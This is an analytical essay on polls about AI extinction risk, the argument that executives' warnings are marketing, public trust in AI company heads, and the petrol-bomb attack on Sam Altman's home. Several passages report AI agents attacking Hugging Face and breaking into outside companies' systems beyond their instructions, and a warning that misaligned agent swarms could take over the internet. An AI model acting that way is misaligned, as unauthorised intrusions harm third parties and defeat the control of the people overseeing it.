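A question that allows one answer counts only first choices. If 100 people all thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of extinction and AI the second most likely, AI would score zero. Rethink Priorities raised this possibility when readers discussed the poll. The gap was much smaller in the YouGov survey from the same month, which asked about each threat separately. In that survey, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44% for AI, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. When people could pick only one threat, nuclear war led AI by more than 10 to 1.

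Party loyalties also affect the ranking. Democrats chose climate change far more often than Republicans did, and some Republicans seem to have picked AI instead. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats put AI first. This difference may reflect the parties' views of climate change more than their views of AI.

In the June poll, Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but half the public gave a figure above 15%, and a minority of very high answers raised the average to 26%. A person who answered 1% could still reasonably agree with the statement, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is a serious risk. Rethink Priorities cautioned that many respondents may not have meant their percentages very precisely.

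Some of the agreement probably came from the habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster reads out. Naming a threat also makes it seem more worrying. In YouGov's poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the human race coming to an end, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race should logically fear its end, so naming a specific cause must have raised the figure. Far fewer people bring up AI when they have to think of the causes themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) describes a survey that asked people in Britain to name three likely causes without a list. Only 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

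### Which objections have aged badly

AI's progress has most weakened the objection that it was too primitive to worry about. One person in 2023 described AI as "just taking information and rewriting it". By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could cite systems good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected, and new results in theoretical physics. This progress doesn't prove that AI could cause extinction, and nobody can yet check one respondent's prediction that it won't within a century. But Siri's inability to take dictation in 2023 is no longer a good reason to be unworried about AI.

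The belief that AI "will always rely on humans" has also become harder to defend, since AI systems increasingly carry out tasks on their own as agents. Whether people could always switch off a much more capable system is still in dispute, but the public seems unwilling to assume they could. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute is an advocacy group, and few people would turn down an off switch, so the figure is better evidence of what voters want than of how worried they are.

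Many people still fear misuse of AI more than extinction. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that AI might threaten human survival, but they were much more worried about people using it to harm others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talk of extinction will not build the public movement needed to get stronger rules. The fact that 59% agreed with the 2023 statement does not refute that argument, because agreeing in a survey takes far less commitment than joining a campaign.

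The objection about priorities has hardly weakened. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% chose AI, behind nuclear war at 55%, climate change at 34%, a pandemic at 26% and an asteroid at 22%. In the 2026 poll that Jain presented, far more voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction than named it as a top issue. Advances in AI do not make nuclear war or climate change less dangerous, so someone could accept what researchers report about its new abilities and still object to the comparison.

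## Executives' warnings and the claim that they are marketing

People who rejected the 2023 extinction statement said almost nothing about who had signed it. By 2026 people were also arguing about the signatories' motives, because some of the starkest warnings about AI were coming from the people who sell it. Many critics explain these warnings with the marketing claim, that AI companies warn of danger to make their products look powerful.

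Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for an immediate moratorium on more powerful AI systems, and launched his own AI company a few months later. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement that May. According to a March 2026 commentary in The Blaze, Musk has since spoken of "only a 20% chance of annihilation", and Amodei of a 25% chance that AI development goes "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

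By March 2026 Amodei had also said that AI could wipe out huge swaths of white-collar jobs, and that he could not rule out that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was conscious. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and companies. He told the business channel CNBC that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters, many of them women who vote Democratic, and increase that of working-class people with vocational training.

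The warnings grew more urgent in the autumn. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He called on the industry to slow down. Altman and Musk backed him within days, and Gibson (2026) wrote in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the call was gaining traction among the heads of the largest AI companies.

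### Frightening the customers

In March, the press had already reacted to the remarks about jobs and power. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* contrasts them with a chief executive's usual task of selling the product. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained on a podcast that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". One remark that Axios collected was hardly a warning. In it, Altman said that AI was unpopular but that people would one day pay for it as they pay for a utility.

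Journalists linked the remarks to an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, and that 57% thought its costs outweighed its benefits, against 34% who thought the opposite. Fortune (2026) similarly linked predictions of job losses to public anxiety, citing an Anthropic report which found that AI could in theory already take over most tasks in business, finance, coding and law.

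In his commentary in The Blaze, Donald Kendal wrote that the executives' talk of catastrophe could sound to voters like Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted". But he listed it as one of several causes of distrust, along with science fiction, fear for jobs, low-quality AI content online and older grievances against technology companies. The NBC interviews ended on 3 March, so they can't show the effect of anything an executive said later that month. A single poll also can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the other causes.

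The executives' warnings may have frightened customers, but few left, and chatbot use in the United States kept growing into early 2026. The political damage was easier to see, as several AI chief executives privately told Axios they feared that a movement to ban AI could gain strength before the 2028 election.

### The argument in four steps

In its strongest form, the marketing claim runs as follows:

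1. Saying that a technology could end jobs or lives is a way of saying that it is extremely powerful.
2. A reputation for power attracts investors and business customers, and a reputation for danger encourages rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot.
3. Companies issue the warnings in order to gain these advantages.
4. The public can therefore discount the danger.

Few critics defend all four steps. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued for the first two in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (October 2026). He wrote that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than the ability to cause extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic had an obvious incentive to make that pitch, since both were considering selling shares to the public. But Serazio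 said the warnings were part of the sales pitch "intentional or not" and granted that the risks could be real, so he did not endorse the third step and rejected the fourth.

Axios reported in March that Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, saw the executives' talk as part fundraising, part justifying their existence, part audience engagement and probably a little ego. Quartz similarly described Amodei's long January essay as a threat assessment that also served as a "positioning statement".

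Sasha Luccioni, who researches AI's environmental impact, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix go much further in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). They call fear of AI a moral panic, the sociologists' term for public outrage that far exceeds the actual harm. In the classic pattern, politicians and newspapers spread fear of a marginal group, such as a youth subculture. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI companies have reversed this pattern by spreading fear of their own product.

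They see three benefits for the companies. Talk of destroying civilisation makes the product seem powerful and so raises its market value. It supports demands for licences and costly compliance procedures, which may keep out smaller rivals. And it distracts from present harms such as strained power grids, polluted air, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission. Luccioni and LaCroix add that the word "AI" helps make this possible because it covers chatbots, climate models and imaginary superintelligences, so people can come to think of many different products as one agent with a will of its own. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they argue, talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like the machines' doing.

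That last point is serious, and it holds even if the agents did behave in ways that nobody intended, because a company is responsible for what it releases. But Luccioni and LaCroix assume part of what they need to prove when they use the label "moral panic." Fear counts as panic only if it exceeds the danger, and they and the executives disagree about whether it does. Someone who thinks the danger is large will see the same headlines as a late and reasonable reaction.

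### Does danger sell?

Some warnings do make the product sound more capable. If Amodei says that AI will soon do the work of a law firm's junior staff, law firms may well want to buy it. Serazio makes the same point about extinction warnings, joking that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. That doesn't quite follow, because a system might help someone design a virus and still send an email to the wrong client.

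Other warnings describe AI products that act outside their instructions. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. An office manager who reads this learns that the agents are capable, but also that they may break into another company's computers while working on something else. This would be an odd way to advertise the agents, although it may help a rival sell a supposedly safer version.

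Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the advertisements he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. So when companies pay to reach consumers, they tend to show AI as useful and harmless. They could still use a different message for other audiences, and Axios argued that what puts off consumers may win over investors and big business customers.

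Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, a few weeks after Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI. The timing is consistent with the claim that such warnings are marketing, but it doesn't establish that the essay persuaded investors, who could also judge the company by its products and accounts. A better test would compare investors' responses to the same company with and without a warning from its chief executive.

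### Has fear brought friendly regulation?

The evidence on regulation is mixed. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic proposed an AI safety bill with federal preemption, which would have overridden the states' own AI laws. Large companies often want a single, lighter national law, and critics seized on the provision. A senior Anthropic official later walked back parts of the bill, and the company said it opposed preemption unless the federal rules were rigorous. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of ultimately wanting to block states from regulating.

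Amodei's proposals in November were harder on his own company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, and would let the government stop a company from releasing a model or even training one. Leading companies might find such rules easier to bear than a start-up would, so the proposals don't disprove the charge of self-interest. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves write that the effect of licensing depends on how governments design it. Still, a company that only wanted comfortable rules would have little reason to propose letting officials shut down its main activity.

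By October, the warnings had failed to win the executives allies in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers and White House advisers were describing AI leaders as a political liability. Republican Senator John Curtis said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to explain AI's value to the public. Bernie Moreno, another Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Democrats saw an opportunity, and Senator Chris Murphy urged his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its data centres. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was developing an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

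Not all of this hostility came from the warnings. Officials were also angry that Amodei had met President Trump in late September without telling him about safety incidents that had affected government websites. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. But the politicians who complained about the warnings did not treat them as an effective sales pitch. Curi reports that they disliked hearing the same people promise prosperity and predict doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

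The evidence also counts against the theory that the warnings distract people from present harms. Public opposition to data centres rose sharply during the first half of 2026, when talk of catastrophe was common. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the opposition as one of the most bipartisan issues in that November's midterm elections. Nothing suggests that the talk of catastrophe stopped people from noticing their power bills, though the opposition might have been even stronger without it.

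### Warnings from before the boom

Critics of the third step, about purpose, often answer that people were warning about AI long before anyone could profit from it. In 1965, before there was an AI industry worth promoting, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and a paper from that year supports him. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who don't lead AI companies, signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives.

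This history shows that marketing departments didn't invent the idea, but not why an executive repeats it in 2026. Companies adopt old ideas when they become useful, and a belief held sincerely in 2016 may be convenient ten years later, with a share sale approaching. Amodei acknowledged the suspicion in his September essay, writing that Anthropic had kept warning and arguing for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, which means bending the rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain.

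A person can also profit from saying something they believe. A roofer who says that a roof leaks will earn money from the repair, and most homeowners would want a second opinion without concluding that the roofer was lying. AI executives are in an odder position, since they sell the thing they say is dangerous. They usually explain that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Amodei has made this argument for years, but a less sincere executive would make it too, so it does little to show whether the speaker is sincere.

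Paul Keary, who runs the executive consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives see the warnings as genuine concern. Those who issue the warnings may find it hard to separate their own sincerity from self-interest, since someone who has staked a career on the belief that AI will transform the world has reasons to keep believing it.

### What follows if the warnings are insincere

The fourth step fails even if the first three are true, because a self-serving statement may still be correct. Probability makes it clearer how much an insincere warning should change someone's mind. The rule for updating a belief is:

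new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. If executives would be equally likely to issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the reader should stay at 5%. If they would be three times as likely to issue it when the danger was real, the odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Proof that the warning was pure marketing would bring the reader back to 5%, not to zero. To go below 5%, the reader would have to think executives were more likely to issue the warning when the danger was not real than when it was.

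If the marketing claim is true, it is a reason to ignore the executives' words and look at other evidence, such as the views of scientists without shares in AI companies, laboratory studies, and incidents that outsiders can investigate. This evidence may support a high or low estimate of the danger. Serazio's position that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising is compatible with either.

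### Six weeks without pretraining

Executives can say that AI is dangerous without giving anything up. They give stronger evidence that they mean it when they do something an insincere executive would not do, such as slowing down their own company. For years, critics had pointed out that the companies warning about the AI race were also competing in it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that it could cite in reply to the claim that its warnings are marketing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained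 model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the six weeks, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The effect is small because Anthropic was delaying one training run and not its research. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this effect.

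The forecasters' estimate of two or three days measures what the world gains, however, and a test of sincerity depends on what Anthropic gives up. A company could lose customers to a rival during a six-week delay that did almost nothing for public safety. It could also give up very little if it had other work for its computers. What Anthropic gives up is much harder for an outsider to estimate than what the world gains.

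Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, raised this problem within hours. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage from the essay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether it was "safety-washing", an empty gesture meant to look responsible. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and need the time for later stages of training anyway. Roger Dearnaley was more positive, noting that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's capabilities to safety work. Another commenter thought that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, somebody inside the company would say so. Early on, readers had given Dearnaley's comment 31 points and Archimedes' 28, so even this unusually well-informed audience was split.

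Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland expects this waiting period to matter more than the delay. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress that he anticipates, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic called the waiting period an "experiment," which leaves open whether it will continue that long.

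The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day promise. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to about 50. After the promise, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found it frustrating that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts that all will turn out well if everyone does their job.

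Häggström and Serazio are both angry with Amodei and doubt what Anthropic is doing, but they want opposite responses from the public. Serazio wants people to notice the sales pitch inside the warning, while Häggström thinks the warning is true but far too mild, and that AI development should stop. A reader who notices only their anger could easily assume they agree.

A company's leaders may believe advanced AI is dangerous and still keep building it. In Dearnaley's rough example, Anthropic's leaders think things have about an 80% chance of going well if they build advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. They would then expect a worse outcome if Anthropic alone stopped. People who sincerely held that view would keep building, but so would people who only wanted the money, so continuing to build is weak evidence either way. The argument depends on the belief that Anthropic is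 the safer builder, which its leaders have strong reasons to find attractive.

Outside checks would be more informative than another essay. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. If they have enough access and freedom to publish, they could also say whether a delay was real.

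### What the public thinks of the executives' motives

Most of the people who make the marketing claim in print are journalists, academics and commentators. The public seems less convinced. In a poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 US adults about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half said the leaders genuinely believed their warnings, while 26% said the statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

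The poll's stated margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, does not account for weighting, but doing so would not put a gap of more than 20 points in doubt. The timing matters more, because interviews began the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown and within days of Jacob Coxon's widely shared resignation from Anthropic, in which he insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt. Opinions may have been different in a month with less news about AI risk.

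Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that those who doubt the leaders' sincerity are a "loud minority" and that the public largely accepts what the leaders say. The numbers fit the word "minority", but the second conclusion goes too far, because people can think Amodei means what he says without thinking he is right.

The poll suggests that some people accept the danger without trusting the AI leaders who warn of it. In the same survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If only half the respondents thought the leaders were sincere, then at least 13% of the sample saw such a risk without saying that the leaders believed in it. The share could be larger, since some who thought the leaders were sincere may have considered the risk small.

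An earlier poll asked about motives more broadly. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes:

| Purpose | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 71% | 72% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% | 71% |
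| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 79% | 65% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 65% | 76% | 68% |

Respondents answered yes or no to each of the four motives, and a majority said yes to each. They did not rank the motives, although CBS News described power and replacing workers as the "top motives" that people see. Since 78% said that companies wanted more power and 71% that they wanted scientific and medical advances, at least 49% said both. Some of that agreement will have come from people's habit of saying yes to pollsters, but the result fits Dowling's view of mixed motives better than the idea that the public sees AI companies as either saviours or frauds.

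The question was about why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it, so it can't test the marketing claim directly. It does show how much suspicion the warnings face. If 78% of Americans still thought in September that the companies wanted power, then at least 28% must have held that view and also believed the leaders' warnings were sincere. This minimum is rough because the two polls surveyed different people four months apart. Politico's question also offered sincerity and marketing as alternatives, so anyone who suspected both, as Serazio does, had no obvious answer.

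## How far people trust the heads of AI companies

Someone can believe that Amodei means his warnings and still not trust him to run an AI company. In August 2026 the news channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab questioned 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine technology executives. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, quotes the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and the answers as "trust" and "don't trust". TechSpot and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* give these results:

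| Executive | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 29% | 71% |
| Sundar Pichai (Google) | 26% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 24% | 75% |
| Peter Thiel (Palantir) | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp (Palantir) | 19% | 81% |

The ninth, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, ranked between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Some headlines overstated the poll's findings. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) leaves out that the poll questioned only people under 35, and Wilkins's changes "don't trust" to "hate".

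Four months earlier, Verasight had asked 2,000 US adults of all ages how favourable or unfavourable their opinion was of various technology executives. Respondents could also say "neither", or that they were not familiar with the person. The figures come from Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) and its companion page, Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026):

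| Opinion, April 2026 | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Not familiar | 50.2% | 30.6% |
| Neither | 24.0% | 23.9% |
| Favourable | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| Unfavourable | 13.3% | 27.8% |

In one poll 75% didn't trust Amodei, and in the other 13% disliked him. The polls also rank the two men differently. Altman was 7 points ahead in the CNBC poll. In the other, among people with an opinion either way, 48% viewed Amodei favourably and 39% Altman, a gap that is probably too large to be chance.

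### How a forced choice treats a stranger

For each executive in the CNBC poll, the two answers add up to 100%, within a point of rounding, so the published figures have no separate category for people who had never heard of him. Respondents who didn't recognise Amodei's name apparently had to guess, and "don't trust" is the sensible guess about a stranger. A question with only two answers therefore groups people who have no reason to trust Amodei with people who have a reason to distrust him.

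A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make:

share answering "trust" = (share who know him × trust among them) + (share who don't × "trust" answers among them)

Suppose that Amodei and Altman are equally trusted, with 42% of the people who know either man trusting him. Suppose also that 6% of those who don't know him answer "trust" anyway. Using Verasight's figures for how many people know each man:

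- Amodei: 0.50 × 42% + 0.50 × 6% = 24%
- Altman: 0.69 × 42% + 0.31 × 6% = 31%

Those are CNBC's two results. Altman's lead could therefore have arisen even if nobody who knew both men trusted Altman more. The calculation doesn't prove that his lead came from being better known, because the 42% and the 6% are invented to fit the results.

Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the results, though. Nearly everyone has heard of Musk and Zuckerberg, and about 70% still don't trust them. Nadella came first despite getting far less publicity than either. Perhaps some respondents judged him by Microsoft, whose software many of them have used since school. The format matters most for people such as Amodei, whom much of the public doesn't know.

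CNBC's results may also reflect the age of its respondents, who were all under 35. Young adults are unusually suspicious of companies that use AI. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79% of Americans aged 18 to 29 don't trust businesses to use it responsibly, the highest share of any age group. Gallup, which conducts that survey with Bentley, found that young adults had become especially sceptical on this point in 2026. A CNBC poll of all ages would probably have found less distrust of the executives. The 79% is also close to Amodei's 75%, as would be expected if many respondents who didn't know him gave their opinion of business in general.

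The polls were also taken four months apart. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by the time of the CNBC poll there had been reports of Anthropic's agents breaking into outside systems as well. The questions also measure different things. "Favourable" covers everything about a person, including his manner and politics, while CNBC asked only about responsible behaviour on AI. Someone who admires Musk's rockets might view him favourably but still rate him badly on AI.

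To find out what the public thinks of Amodei himself, a pollster would ask whether people had heard of him, then ask only those who had whether they trusted him. Verasight's design comes closer to this than CNBC's. But Verasight recruited its panel partly through random postal addresses and random text messages and partly through online ads, so the panel isn't a pure probability sample.

### Leaders, companies and independent experts

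Pollsters can avoid relying on unfamiliar names by asking about AI executives as a group. When Quinnipiac University did this in September 2026, 45% of US adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% said "not so much". Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. The 74% with little or no trust is consistent with the low percentages who disliked Amodei in Verasight's results, since people can distrust the heads of AI companies without being able to name one.

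In late 2025, Anthropic asked its 52,000 respondents whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest share for any institution on the list. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. The result is easier to believe because an AI company has no obvious reason to invent such a poor result for AI companies, although the finding suits Anthropic's campaign for mandatory independent testing.

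The question also sets a high bar. Some of the 85% who didn't choose AI companies may think the companies are honest but still not want them to oversee something in which they have a stake.

AI companies ranked higher in a survey that asked a different question. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the share who distrusted each group from the share who trusted it. AI companies scored −14, better than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22), social media (−23) and the federal government, which had ranked above AI companies in Anthropic's survey. Both results can be right, because a voter may suspect that officials would use AI to spy on people and still think that elected governments, rather than companies, should write the rules. Only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and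 their friends (+5) scored above zero.

Independent experts led in Anthropic's survey, although their 43% is still a minority. When CNBC asked young adults who should set the rules for AI, 40% chose the federal government, 36% chose an independent expert body, and 8% said nobody should regulate AI. Experts may seem more honest than officials, but they can't impose fines. Many of Anthropic's respondents also wanted penalties. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, compared with 29% for independent watchdogs with real power.

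People who trust AI companies more don't seem to want less supervision of them. About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and in private life, and they trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public.

### Doubts about competence, honesty and motives

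None of these questions shows what people distrust about the heads of AI companies. Someone may doubt that Altman can control what his company builds, that he says what he believes, or that he wants what is good for them. The source credibility theory from the Yale experiments groups honesty and motives together as trustworthiness. For AI risk warnings, it helps to separate the two because they give a listener different reasons to believe or disbelieve a warning.

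Doubts about AI companies' competence can make warnings from their executives either less or more believable. If people think executives don't understand AI well enough to predict what it will do, they have little reason to trust forecasts of catastrophe or reassurances. But if people doubt that a company can control its own systems, they have more reason to believe a warning about loss of control, because such failures are part of what the warning describes. Reports of agents breaking into other firms' computers give people reason to doubt that companies can control their systems.

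Doubts about a speaker's honesty make almost everything they say less useful. If Altman would say whatever suited him, a listener couldn't learn much about AI from either his warnings or his reassurances, and would need other evidence, as with a warning that turned out to be marketing.

Doubts about a speaker's motives weaken reassurances more than admissions. Most buyers discount a used-car dealer's claim that the gearbox is fine, but they pay attention if he says it is about to fail, because he had a good reason to keep quiet.

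For example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. The listener expects the company to call the model safe 95% of the time if it is safe, and 80% of the time if it is dangerous, because the company wants to sell it. In the remaining cases, the company reports a danger.

- If the company says the model is safe, the chance of danger falls from 50% to 80/(80 + 95), or 46%.
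- If the company admits to a danger, the chance rises from 50% to 20/(20 + 5), or 80%.

A listener who distrusts an AI company's motives is hardly swayed by its reassurances but is swayed a great deal by its admissions. An admission has this effect only if the listener believes the company would rather not make it. Someone who thinks the company's warnings are marketing will doubt this about a forecast of catastrophe, but less easily about a report that the company's own agents carried out a break-in.

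Some evidence suggests that Americans' doubts are mainly about motives. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac University, interpreted the university's poll this way, saying Americans "are not convinced AI's advances are in their interests". Her reading fits the CBS News and Politico polls, in which far more people suspected the companies of wanting power than described their leaders' warnings as marketing.

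Distrust of AI company leaders doesn't generally lead people to dismiss the danger of AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, and 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. At least 47% therefore gave both answers, which is more than six in ten of the distrustful. Their concern may have come from scientists, films or the news, not the executives. We can't tell from the totals whether distrustful people are more worried than trusting ones, because Quinnipiac would have to publish the answers to one question broken down by the other.

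### The attack at Sam Altman's home

Three in ten Americans told Verasight in April 2026 that they weren't familiar with Altman, although the interviews began eleven days after an attack on his home had put him on the front pages. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at his house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

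Federal prosecutors allege that a Texas man travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Investigators say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in May (SFist, 2026), and his lawyer said he had acted in a mental health crisis and had not wanted to hurt anyone. By July she was describing his condition at the time as acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

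If the prosecutors are right, the attacker believed the extinction warning and wanted to kill one of the people who signed it. This is much more hostile than distrust. A person who distrusts Altman expects him to mislead people or put profit first, but can still want him and his family to be safe.

Roytburg's *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (2026) found that older commentators were mostly sympathetic to Altman, while comments on Instagram and TikTok were largely unsympathetic. One person wrote, "He's not scared enough," and another wrote, "Finally some good news on my feed." Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that several X users called the attack "justified". One called the suspect a hero alongside Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence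 against tech figures* (2026) describes similar comments on TikTok.

The cheering was real, since three news organisations saw it. But none counted the cheering comments, and the ones they quote give almost no reasons. Some commenters may have been joking, and people who were shocked may not have commented.

Polls on political violence give a very different impression. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), a survey of 1,115 adult citizens later that month, 84% said it was never justified for politicians to call for violence against their enemies, and 5% said it sometimes was. This is only a rough guide, because the question was about politicians' calls for violence rather than petrol bomb attacks. Even polls may overstate support for violence. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from a research institute at Ohio State University, describes a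 survey that used AI to ask people follow-up questions about their answers. It found far less support for violence than recent polls with fixed answers, including one in which 24% saw some instances as justified. As with the trust question, a fixed list of answers can suggest views that people turn out not to hold when asked what they mean.

Anger about AI is much more common than support for violence. Roytburg cites a Gallup poll in which about a third of Generation Z said AI made them angry and nearly half said it made them afraid. Alex Hanna, who researches AI's social effects, told Roytburg that most of the people angry at AI were ordinary consumers who hadn't got what companies promised them. Hanna thought treating them as part of the extinction debate missed the cause of their anger.

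Others did blame that debate. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told AFP that talk of extinction radicalises the most vulnerable people. Campaigners for a pause or a ban condemned the attack. One group, Stop AI, said the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told that it would. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some X users pointed out that AI executives had themselves often suggested the technology could end in disaster.

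Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". His colleagues disagreed about how OpenAI should speak to the public. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that the company needed to make clear how good AI would be for people and their families. Jason Wolfe, who works there on making AI systems reflect human values, objected that the company should earn trust by making the benefits real and "being honest about risks and uncertainty". After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe said that his impression of them had changed and that Lehane also wanted honest communication. Wolfe's approach has a better chance of winning over people who doubt the company's motives, because they already discount what it says about AI's benefits.

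## Elon Musk: how views of one man affect views of AI

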